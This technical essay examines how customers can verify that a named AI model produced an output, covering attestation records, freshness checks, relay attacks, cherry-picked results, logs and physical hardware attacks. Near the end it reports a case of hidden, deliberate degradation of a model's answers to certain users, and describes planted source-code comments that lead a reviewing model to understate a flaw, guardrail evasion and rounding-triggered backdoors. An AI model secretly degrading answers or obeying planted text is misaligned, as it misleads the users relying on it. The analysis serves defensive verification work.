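An operator can relabel a model even if the attested program correctly records everything it can observe. An AIR record contains a readable model name in `model_id`, which the operator chooses, and a hash of the weights in `model_hash`. Suppose the operator loads model B but enters "model A" in the settings. The program hashes the files it loaded, copies the name from the settings and signs both. The record then contains model B's correct hash beside model A's name.

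AIR doesn't require the verifier to compare the model with an expected value. The mandatory checks confirm that the hash has the right length and isn't all zeros, and that the name isn't empty. A customer may choose to compare the hash, the name or both with expected values. A verifier that compares only the name will accept a record that has the expected name but another model's hash.

The program should therefore always compare the hash with a trusted value for model A and display the name from that trusted source instead of the one in the record.

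Other formats have similar fields. ManKier's *gh-attestation-verify*, a manual page for GitHub's command-line tool, warns that users can often control the metadata in an in-toto predicate. The person requesting the record may therefore have typed in an entry such as "model: A". The signature prevents later changes to the entry, but the verifier needs other evidence that it is true.

### The checks in order

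A verifier can combine these defences in one procedure. The order of the checks matters because any field could come from an attacker until the signature is verified, and AIR forbids verifiers from interpreting any of its signed fields before then.

1. Obtain the issuer's public key, the expected model hash and the list of acceptable algorithms from sources that the sender of the record doesn't control. This stops key substitution, and relabelling by an impostor who supplies their own key.
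2. Check the record's format, and reject unknown, duplicate or unsigned fields. This stops an intermediary from adding a false name outside the signature.
3. Verify the signature over bytes with labels and lengths, and reject weak keys. This stops forgery, shifted field boundaries, signatures from other protocols and keys that accept every message. For a mathematical proof, recompute the challenges from the complete public statement, which stops somebody from moving the proof to another output.
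4. If the record relies on attested hardware, confirm that the quote contains the signing key and that the measurement belongs to an approved program. This stops an attacker from pairing a stolen key with another program's quote.
5. Confirm that the record is of the expected type. This stops a virus scan from passing as a security review.
6. Hash the output in hand and compare the result with the record. This stops substitution.
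7. Hash the verifier's own copy of the request, or compare the request hash with a trusted commitment. This stops somebody from presenting a genuine answer under another question.
8. Compare the model hash and configuration with the trusted values, and display the model's name from the trusted source. This stops relabelling.
9. Check the nonce or the record's unique identifier, which stops replay.
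10. Accept the output only if every required check has returned success. Treat an error, a missing field or an unreadable record as a failure. This stops the kind of substitution that the Ruby library detected and then allowed.

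## When the output was made, and for whom

Last year's review of version 4.0, presented as a review of version 5.0, can mislead the customer even if every field in its record, including the date, is true. The customer hasn't seen the code, so they can't tell from the request hash which version was reviewed, and their program may not display the date.

A published commitment to version 5.0 would expose this trick, because the request hash wouldn't match it. The commitment wouldn't help with a review that is out of date. Suppose version 5.0 is a year old, and last month researchers published an attack on a library it uses. A review from before then would cover the right code but still mislead the customer, because it predates the attack.

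Designers disagree about whether a record must prevent replay. A proof that model A turns a given input into a given output stays true, and someone who only wants to know which model wrote a text may not care when it was written. In AEX the nonce is optional, and Guan notes that it helps to detect replay only if the verifier also has a freshness policy or remembers earlier records. Tsyrulnikov also makes the nonce optional in an AIR record, but forbids a verifier to present the record as evidence about a TEE unless the verifier has checked a nonce or rejected repeated identifiers.

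### Four defences against an old record

| Defence | What a successful check shows | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce from the verifier | The issuer signed after the verifier drew the nonce | The party that drew it |
| List of identifiers already seen | This verifier has not accepted this record before | Whoever keeps the list |
| Limit on the record's age | The record is recent by the issuer's clock | Anyone who trusts that clock |
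| Fresh quote for a session or an output | A genuine TEE with the approved program answered after the verifier drew the nonce | The party that drew the nonce |

AIR requires a nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness, so nobody can prepare records for every possible value in advance. The nonce must also come from the party that wants the assurance. If the issuer chose it, that party could not use it to tell an old record from a new one.

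A nonce is evidence of when an output was made only for the party that drew it. Suppose the customer draws a nonce on Monday, receives the review on Tuesday and passes everything to an auditor a year later. The customer knows that nobody had the number before Monday, but the auditor sees only a random number that somebody could have drawn at any time. A dishonest firm could commission a review with its own nonce in January and tell an auditor in December that it drew the nonce the week before.

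Nonces are also awkward when one review has many readers. The firm could collect nonces from fifty customers and put a hash of the list in the request, but a customer who arrives next month would be too late to add one.

A public value can solve both problems. Sokolov notes that the IETF's attestation architecture includes three ways to establish freshness: synchronised clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers. An epoch identifier is a value that a trusted party sends to everyone at intervals. If the values are unpredictable and somebody archives them with their dates, a record containing Tuesday's value can't be older than Tuesday, and any auditor can confirm this. AIR doesn't yet have a field for epoch identifiers.

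Even a perfect nonce can only show when an output was signed, not when it was computed. A service could take an answer from its cache, add today's nonce and sign the result. In an attested design, the customer has to rely on the program's code to prevent this.

The list of identifiers only stops a second use of the same record. This matters when each record should count only once, for instance if a company pays a contractor for each reviewed file. The list doesn't catch last year's security review, because the customer has never seen that record.

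A time limit does catch it. The verifier accepts a record only if

now − max_age ≤ iat ≤ now + clock_skew

where iat is the time in the record, max_age is the oldest acceptable age, and clock_skew is a small allowance for clocks that disagree. With a limit of 30 days, the old review fails at once. The limit also keeps the list of identifiers manageable, since the program can delete those of records too old to pass. At a million records a day, 30 days of AIR's 16-byte identifiers take up about 480 megabytes.

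A time limit depends on the TEE's clock, and on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the TEE takes the time from the host machine, which the operator runs. The limit therefore protects against the software firm, which can't alter a signed date, but not against an operator that sets the clock wrong. Compromised software could also sign records in advance with later dates. Tsyrulnikov says that verifiers should treat a successful check of this kind as "recentness, not freshness".

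### What a quote from start-up leaves open

Suppose the hardware made its quote when the review program started on 1 March, and the program signs a review on 20 June. The quote shows that the signing key belongs to an attested program, but it contains no information about what happened in June. Tsyrulnikov warns that a valid AIR record doesn't establish that a particular inference happened at a particular time, even if the hardware, the program and the link between key and quote are sound.

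A fresh quote containing the customer's nonce closes part of this gap, because it shows that a genuine TEE was still running and answering in June. If the quote also covers the hash of the output, as in Sokolov's design, the hardware signs the output together with the nonce. This is the strongest of the four defences, but a fresh quote may only repeat the measurement taken at launch. If an attacker took over the program through a bug in May, the June quote could therefore still look normal.

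A quote for each connection is a compromise. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort existing designs by how long the tie between evidence and connection lasts: for the life of a stored key, until the operator renews it, or for one session. Their system, TLSLatch, makes the tie last for one session. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and at the start of each one the server creates a temporary key share. TLSLatch attests that this share came from inside the TEE and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

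On three client operating systems, 1-kilobyte requests finished 57% to 66% sooner than with an existing attested gateway that runs one encrypted connection inside another. Speed is therefore a weak reason to rely on a months-old quote. But a session quote shows when the connection was made, and the customer still needs a signed output hash to tie the review to that connection.

### When a relay does harm

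A fresh quote can still come from the wrong machine. Whether that matters depends on what the customer wants to know.

Suppose the AI service claims to run its own attested machine but forwards the whole request to another company's. That machine runs model A and signs the review with its attested key. This doesn't harm a customer who only wants to know which model wrote the review, and honest resellers work in much the same way. As long as the attested key must sign the output, a relay can't pass off model B's review as model A's.

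It can still falsify a claim about where the machine is, who runs it or who could read the request. Location can matter because a hospital, for example, may have to keep patient data in one country. Ownership matters because somebody with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its TEE. *TEE Anchor* therefore adds an endorsement from the organisation that guards the machine, but explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

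The software firm would worry most about its secret code. Gu and colleagues define an "endpoint-substitution relay", in which the firm's program connects to an attacker's computer and accepts it as the service. The attacker reads the code, forwards it to the real service and returns the real review. The record can be correct in every field, so checking it afterwards won't reveal the theft.

Gu and colleagues describe two sets of resources that are enough for this attack:

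T and R, or T and B

T is the ability to pass as the service, usually by holding the private key for its web certificate. R is access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts. B is a copy of the secret that the attestation vouches for. For the first route, the attacker must also be able to read what reaches the accepted endpoint.

In some designs, the web certificate and the attestation depend on the same private key. Whoever steals that key has both T and B and can carry out the attack from an ordinary computer. TLSLatch separates the two by attesting a new secret for every connection, so the stolen certificate key is no longer enough. An attacker with T and R may still succeed.

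### What formal analysis has found

Researchers can test such protocols with ProVerif and Tamarin, two programs that search a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The results are reliable only if the model is accurate, including in what it assumes the attacker can do.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined "attested TLS", which combines attestation with the set-up of an encrypted connection. They found diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft standard. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any machine in the world can divert the connection to a compromised machine. The same IETF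 draft attributes the attacks to the evidence lacking a unique hardware identifier.

Relay attacks, in which an attacker makes the client accept evidence from a different machine, are a separate problem. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection while it is being set up. All seven allowed this attack.

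In TLS, the two sides first agree on a shared secret, then derive a key for the rest of the setup, and finally derive the application key, which protects the request and the answer. The analysis examined which of these the evidence was tied to.

| What ties the evidence to the connection | Shared secret | Set-up key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce from the client, the server's public key, or a nonce and the key | No | No | No |
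| A value called the early exporter, alone or with the others | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

Evidence sent during set-up has to arrive before the server's last set-up message, too early to tie it to the application key. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after set-up instead, which adds one round trip. In a November version, *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, they write that they "believe" this can tie the evidence to the application key, which is weaker than a proof.

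They also take a side in a dispute over the standard, and their model lets the attacker learn a private key that the TEE generated for the connection, which an ordinary network attacker wouldn't have. Still, the ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the work, the developers of the draft standard withdrew it, and two suppliers, Cocos AI and Privasys, switched to attesting after the connection is set up. The researchers say Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing remain vulnerable. Sardar (2026) adds in a slide presentation that Meta's design did not ensure that its evidence was fresh, even after an extensive review by Trail of Bits.

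A Tamarin analysis of another protocol had a better result. *PRA-TLS* makes resistance to relay an explicit goal and shows that the protocol's encrypted nonce achieves it. The proof assumes that the attacker can't modify the Linux kernel or the program that collects the evidence. The protocol attests the application that calls a TEE, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an AI service.

### Many valid records, one on show

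The firm has an easier way to mislead the customer. Suppose model A reports the serious flaw in 90% of its reviews of version 5.0 and overlooks it in the rest. The firm orders twenty reviews. The chance that at least one overlooks the flaw is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If one does, the firm shows it to the customer and deletes the others.

All four defences fail here. The firm can put the customer's nonce in all twenty requests, each record has its own identifier, all the dates are recent, and the hardware can supply a fresh quote every time. A provider can do the same to an auditor by generating many answers to a test question and submitting the best.

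Fixing the randomness would help. If the customer's nonce alone determined the seed, and the software were fully repeatable, twenty identical requests would produce twenty identical reviews. Solberg's Sable already derives its seed partly from the nonce. The firm could still vary the wording of the request, so the customer would have to fix the wording in advance too.

AIR's sequence number is weak evidence of missing records, because it resets when the program restarts and a compromised program can write any number. An operator concerned about privacy may also give every record the same number. Even an accurate counter would give the customer little information if it counted everyone's requests. If the review is number 13, the previous twelve may have been for other firms.

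### What a public log adds

An auditor who can't rely on someone else's nonce needs independent evidence of the date. A transparency log, like the public log that Sello uses for its receipts, can provide it. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF framework for such logs. An issuer submits a signed statement and gets back a proof that the log includes it. An AIR record lacks some of the fields that SCITT requires, so Tsyrulnikov suggests placing the record inside a second signed statement.

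A nonce gives the earliest time the issuer could have signed a record, and the log's date gives the latest. If a record contains a public value from Tuesday and enters the log on Wednesday, an auditor can place the signature between those two times without trusting the issuer's clock. The date of the inference remains uncertain because the service could have run the model earlier.

But a log can't reveal a record that nobody submitted. If the firm orders twenty reviews and logs one, the log looks the same as if it had ordered only one.

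The log's operator can also cheat by showing different readers different histories or by presenting an old version of the log as current (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*). Readers can detect this by comparing what they see or by relying on independent witnesses. Running a log inside a TEE protects that log, but a provider could still run two genuine logs, write the embarrassing entries to one and show customers the other.

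### Making omissions visible

Tsyrulnikov lists four possible remedies, which solve different problems: compulsory submission, counters that only go up, a manifest for each session, and clients that require proof of inclusion.

A customer can make sure the review they receive is in the log by rejecting any review without proof of inclusion, but the nineteen reviews the firm discarded can still be missing. If the firm ordered all twenty in one session, a session manifest, which is a signed list of everything the program produced in that session, would expose them. A persistent counter for each version of the code would cover several sessions, provided that restarting the program didn't reset it.

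Compulsory submission is the most thorough remedy if attested software enforces it. Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, does this for a different purpose. When an AI agent needs to send a user's private data outside its TEE, CORDE first writes the contents, the recipient and the reason to a log. It releases the data only after the log has confirmed the entry. The log generates its key pair inside a TEE, and the public key identifies it. Users check that the agent writes to the log with this key, and later that the entries they read come from the same log, which prevents the trick with two logs.

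On an agent benchmark with frequent calls to outside services, logging added 0.44% to the time per task. An AI service could apply the same rule to its answers by releasing a review only after logging its record.

For the security review, each entry would also need the firm's published commitment to version 5.0, so that the customer could find every review of that code. The firm could try to get around this by changing a comment in the code, which would change the hash, but that fails if the customer accepts only reviews of the committed version. The firm could still run trial reviews on another AI service that keeps no log, learn which wording hides the flaw, and submit only that request to the logged service.

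A complete log also has drawbacks. If the log is unavailable, the service has to stop releasing answers. The log may reveal how often a firm has its code reviewed, unless the operator restricts who can read the entries. AIR covers only successful inferences, so a model's refusal to review the code would leave no AIR record to submit. Tsyrulnikov points to a separate proposal for logging refusals.

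### How much freshness a use needs

How recent an output must be for a particular use depends largely on how quickly answers go out of date, which can be measured. An auditor could take a few hundred old security reviews, have the current model review the same code with up-to-date information on known attacks, and record how old each review was when its conclusion changed. If almost none changed within 90 days, a 90-day limit would be reasonable, and a new review for every customer would be wasteful. For an agent that approves payments, an answer may be out of date within seconds, so each approval needs its own nonce.

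The second is how much the answers vary between runs. The auditor could run the same review a thousand times and count how many miss a known serious flaw. If one in ten misses it, a firm that can discard reviews will soon get one that does, and a record without a complete log is worth little. If the rate is one in a thousand, twenty attempts would have only about a 2% chance of producing such a review, although a firm with enough at stake could pay for seven hundred and have an even chance. The auditor should repeat the test with different wordings of the request, since the firm can also choose the wording.

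The operator also has to decide who will need convincing. If only the customer who ordered the output will check it, a nonce is enough to date the signature. If a court or regulator may check it years later, someone has to log the record when the output is made, because nobody can add an independent date afterwards.

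## Does a valid record show that the named model wrote the output

A record can match the security review byte for byte, contain the customer's nonce, and still be wrong about which model wrote the review. The binding ties the review to a statement, and the statement may be false. Its truth depends on a chain with four links:

name → model hash → loaded weights → computation → output

Each link can break while the other three hold.

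1. The service publishes the hash of model B's weights as the hash of model A's.
2. The program hashes model A's files but loads different weights.
3. The program loads model A's weights, then skips some layers or alters the activations.
4. The program runs model A correctly, throws the result away and returns text from model B.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges the last three for AIR. The model hash doesn't by itself prove that the program loaded or ran those weights, and the hashes of the request and response don't prove that the model produced the response from the request.

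The four views secure different links.

| View | Name to hash | Hash to loaded weights | Weights to computation | Computation to output | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's signature | Service's word | Service's word | Service's word | Service's word | The service |
| Attested hardware | Needs an outside source | Secured if the program hashes what it loads | Secured if the GPU is attested too | Secured if the program signs only text it generated | The chip makers, whoever reviewed the program, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
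| Proof of the computation | Needs an outside source | Covered by the proof, which starts from the committed weights | Secured fully, or for most of the work if the proof samples it | Secured for the tokens covered, as strictly as the acceptance rule | The cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof |
| Re-running or sampling | Needs an outside source, such as the developer's own download | Covered by the check, which uses the right weights | Tested within a tolerance | Tested only if the check covers the choice of each token | Whoever does the check |

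None of the views secures the first link by itself. A proof can remove the need to trust the service for the other three links, but someone still has to say which weights the name "model A" refers to.

### Hashing the files and running the model

Suppose a program hashes the published files of an open model with 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. While loading them, it rounds every weight to one of 16 values, so each weight needs only 4 bits and the model takes up about 4 GB in memory. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. The hash in the record is correct for the published files, but the program generates the output with the rounded weights.

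Serving programs offer this kind of conversion as an ordinary setting. If the setting is in a configuration file that the hardware doesn't measure, the quote looks the same whether or not the program converts the weights. A record therefore needs to include the number format in use or a hash of the weights after conversion.

A machine's operator controls its disk and could swap the weights file after the program hashes it but before the program loads it. The program can prevent this by loading the weights into protected memory and hashing them there.

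A check on the computation can catch conversion at load time only if it is fine-grained enough. Song tested an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B against the 16-bit original. Comparing results only at the boundaries between layers found errors in blocks that made up 3.3% of the computation, because the rounding allowance for a whole layer is large enough to hide most of the difference. Checking each matrix multiplication separately raised the share to 68%, and the largest errors in the bad blocks were typically 55 to 312 times the allowance. When Song substituted another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the errors were at least 1,380 times the allowance. Song simulated the 8-bit arithmetic, so real 8-bit hardware could give somewhat different figures.

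### Attesting a large model in use

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests the middle of the chain on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100.

1. The customer, or someone acting for them, sends a request and a fresh challenge.
2. The attested program loads the model, the tokenizer and the request into the TEE's memory and hashes them there.
3. It runs the model on the GPU. The GPU supplies its own attestation, and an encrypted session set up at launch ties it to the TEE.
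4. The program hashes the response, combines all the hashes with the challenge and obtains a quote that covers them.

For a conversation, the program also hashes the earlier questions and answers, since they affect the next reply. The customer compares the model's hash with a reference value from a trusted authority.

PAL\*M can attest quantization as a separate step. The resulting record contains the quantization method and the hashes of the original and converted weights. If a later record for the security review contains the hash of the converted weights, the customer can trace those weights back to the ones the developer published. Attestation increased the time to convert Llama-3.1-8B from 774 to 813 seconds, and a service needs to do this only once per version.

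Attesting replies cost more in relative terms.

| Model | One prompt, without and with PAL\*M | Session of 50 prompts, without and with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 and 43.3 seconds | 227.0 and 256.2 seconds |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 and 40.6 seconds | 471.2 and 489.7 seconds |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 and 29.9 seconds | 232.7 and 249.4 seconds |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that overhead made up 45.5% to 66.4% of the total time for one prompt and 3.8% to 11.4% for a session. The single-prompt percentages make the slowdown seem smaller than it is, because the Llama test took almost three times as long with PAL\*M as without it.

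For each model, PAL\*M added nearly the same total number of seconds whether the model answered one prompt or fifty. Almost all of that time goes into hashing the weights, so a service that keeps a model loaded for days could spread that time over thousands of replies. At the speed measured for Llama, hashing a 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take about 24 minutes at each start.

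The session figures may also make the system look better than it is. Obtaining the attestation took 0.75 seconds for one Llama prompt and 0.92 seconds for the whole session, which suggests that the session had only one attestation. A customer who wants a separate record for every reply would probably wait most of a second longer for each one.

The team verified the protocol with Tamarin, but modeled the GPU and the TEE as a single trusted unit and left out physical attacks.

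### Who vouches for the model commitment

If the AI service publishes a commitment to model B but labels it "model A", every later proof still succeeds, because the committed weights did produce each output. The customer can detect the fraud only by getting model A's commitment from someone else. Ticong makes the same point about FlashProve, where customers need a trusted party to vouch for the commitment.

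Checking that the named model wrote the output is easiest for open models. Anyone can recompute the commitment in Solberg's Sable, but a commitment that includes secret random values can't be reproduced from the weights alone.

Even with open weights, a model's name can be ambiguous. Solberg notes that FlashProve's test used a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick. A commitment to that release may be accurate and still not match the files that Meta published. The customer has to decide which releases count as "Llama 4 Maverick".

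For a closed model, usually only the developer knows the correct commitment value. This is enough to check a reseller, as long as the customer gets the value directly from the developer. If the developer runs the service, the customer has to trust the same party they are trying to check. The developer could at least publish its commitments in a public log, so that it can't secretly give different customers different values for the same model name.

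According to Help Net Security, outside evaluators currently can't confirm that a service gives its customers the model they tested. With proofs, an evaluator could test the model through the public service, require a proof for each answer, and publish the scores next to the commitment. The customer would then know that the weights that produced the security review had received those scores, which for many purposes is more useful than knowing the model's name.

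But the evaluator's statement can go out of date quickly. FlashProve's commitments can be used for only a fixed number of proofs, and FlashProve-Next's published value changes whenever the service changes its hidden prompt. Someone then has to vouch for the new value, or the service has to prove that the weights are the same.

### When another model writes the text first

A service can obtain a valid record naming model A for text that model A didn't write, without faking any of model A's computation. In what Song calls laundering, the service has a cheap model B write the security review, then runs model A over the finished text. This costs much less than writing the review with model A, and the resulting activations do come from model A's weights.

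The activation fingerprints in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) can't reveal that another model wrote the text if model A then processed it to produce the record. A verifier therefore has to check whether model A would have chosen each token. This check gives a definite answer only if a fixed seed determines the random choices, as in Token-DiFR. Without a fixed seed, almost every token from a similar model will look plausible.

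How well such a test works depends on how often the two models disagree. Suppose model B's word breaks the rule at one position in five. In FlashProve-Next, 105 random samples would all miss these words with probability 0.8^105, or about one in 15 billion, and a service that keeps retrying may be able to make that many attempts. The default threshold of 0.5 doesn't cover this case, so a customer worried about laundering should ask for 0.2 or lower on the token choices. If the work of proving grows with the total number of samples, lowering the threshold to 0.2 for the token choices alone would take about 1.7 times as much work as the default.

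The service could also correct the text. Suppose model B drafts "One minor flaw in the payment module". Model A processes the draft in one pass, and the sampling rule selects "One" and then "serious". The service keeps "One", replaces "minor" with "serious", discards the rest and asks model B to continue from there. It repeats this until every token is the one that model A's scores and the fixed random values select.

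Many honest services already work this way to save time, using a technique called speculative decoding. Song therefore treats laundering as legitimate if every token in the final text complies. This seems right, because the customer receives the text that model A would have chosen, and model B affected only the speed. Song's proof is meant to show only that the service holds a valid trace of the computation, not which machine did the work or in what order.

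FlashProve-Next accepts only the form of speculative decoding in which model A's scores and the committed random values determine each token. The standard form also uses a random decision to accept or reject each draft token, so a verifier couldn't tell whether the service had accepted a token correctly or just because it was convenient. A service that keeps draft tokens without checking them is cheating under Song's rules.

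When an answer is short, a service can retry until the model gives a particular answer and still produce a valid proof. The random values in FlashProve-Next depend partly on a nonce that the service draws, and Song's guarantee doesn't cover a service that draws repeatedly and keeps the result it prefers. If the customer asks for a one-word verdict and model A answers "safe" 10% of the time, the service needs ten draws on average to get a valid proof of "safe". Redrawing won't make a thousand-word review from model B compliant.

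On attested hardware, the program's code can prevent laundering. If the program generates every token itself and signs nothing that came from outside, the operator cannot insert model B's text unless the hardware fails.

### Physical attacks on attested hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, demonstrated in 2025, that defeats the memory protection of current Intel and AMD server processors. On Intel machines, the researchers used it to extract the keys that establish that a quote comes from genuine hardware. The machines had all current updates, and Intel's status check rated them as fully trusted.

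The attacker needs physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, which let companies dismiss physical attacks as impractical. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's attestation for GPUs.

The Hacker News (2025) notes that two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, came out only weeks earlier. Keysight (2025) explains that they affect Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with an older type of memory, and don't directly apply to Intel TDX. In one demonstration, the hardware attested a backdoored virtual machine as genuine.

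A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen record-signing key. The thief can sign a quote with any measurement, including that of the approved program, and put their own public key in the quote's free field. They can then write a record with model A's hash for a review by model B. The record passes AIR's full procedure because every check ultimately depends on the stolen key, so the customer can't detect the forgery. The chip maker can revoke the key only if somebody discovers the theft.

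Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on software very close to the use in question. They attacked applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala, including one that provides access to a language model. The applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection, using GPU attestation from a different computer. This relay breaks the assumption in PAL\*M's formal analysis that the GPU and the TEE form one trusted unit.

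Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator guards the machines. According to SC Media, neither company plans to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, and they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

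The companies' reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre, but the second view is meant largely for customers who don't trust the operator. A small host that owns its servers has all the access it needs to forge records. Renting from a large cloud company doesn't fully solve the problem. If the customer's program accepts a quote from any genuine processor, a dishonest service can rent its servers from a reputable cloud, buy one machine of its own, and sign all its false records with that machine's key.

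The remedy is to restrict which processors the customer accepts. Chuang and colleagues report that by 2026 several projects were moving towards proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, or towards lists of approved individual processors. Cloud companies don't always provide the necessary evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation included no real endorsement from Google as the operator for either Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

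A mathematical proof doesn't depend on any of this, because a false proof fails wherever the service made it.

### What the right weights leave open

Suppose all four links hold, and model A's weights did produce the review. The service can still have interfered with how the model answered.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Fable. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that the card described a classifier that would detect when somebody used Fable to develop advanced language models, which the terms of service prohibited. Fable's answers to those requests would then get worse without the user being told. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the policy so that such requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch.

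The card named three possible methods, and they would have left different traces in a record.

- Changing the prompt leaves the weights and the computation intact. Only a record that covers the complete prompt, including hidden instructions, would be affected.
- Steering vectors are numbers that the service adds to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. The model hash remains correct, but an exact proof or a close check of the computation would fail.
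- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can add a small set of extra weights to the model. A program that hashes only the main files would miss them, while a proof for the original weights would fail.

A service could evade even a full proof by committing to the interference in advance. If the committed configuration includes a rule for adding a discouraging prompt to certain requests, following that rule counts as correct behaviour. The commitment prevents the service from changing the rule unnoticed, but it doesn't let the customer read the rule. By contrast, the switch to Opus 4.8 is easy to record because the record can name the model that answered.

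Forethought warns that a company could make hidden changes that affect only a small group of users, or one person. This is a good reason to attach a record to every output, because an auditor's own requests would never reveal such a change.

Forethought proposes that companies publish standards for the whole system as well as for the model, and promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind. It considers such promises weak protection and wants outside verification to follow.

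Proof that a safety check ran can also give false comfort. Jin and colleagues warn that a developer can get harmful answers past an attested guardrail. The developer has the guardrail's code and can privately test answers against it until a harmful one passes. An agent that sells bad investments could learn to phrase its advice to pass the guardrail. The record would correctly show that the guardrail approved the answer, but a user might take this to mean that the answer is safe.

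The software firm could try something similar on model A. It could add a comment to its source code saying that outside experts have already examined the payment module and found only minor issues. If model A relies on the comment, its review will understate the flaw, even though the request, weights and computation all match the record. The published commitment to version 5.0 would also cover the comment, so the customer would need an auditor to read the code to find it.

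The model's weights may also contain a backdoor. Song cites work showing that somebody can tamper with a model during its development so that normally harmless rounding differences between machines change its answers. The model's hash would still be correct, since it describes the tampered weights, and the proof would succeed. Song says verifiable inference can't detect such backdoors, so whoever tests the model has to find them before the customer decides to trust its name.
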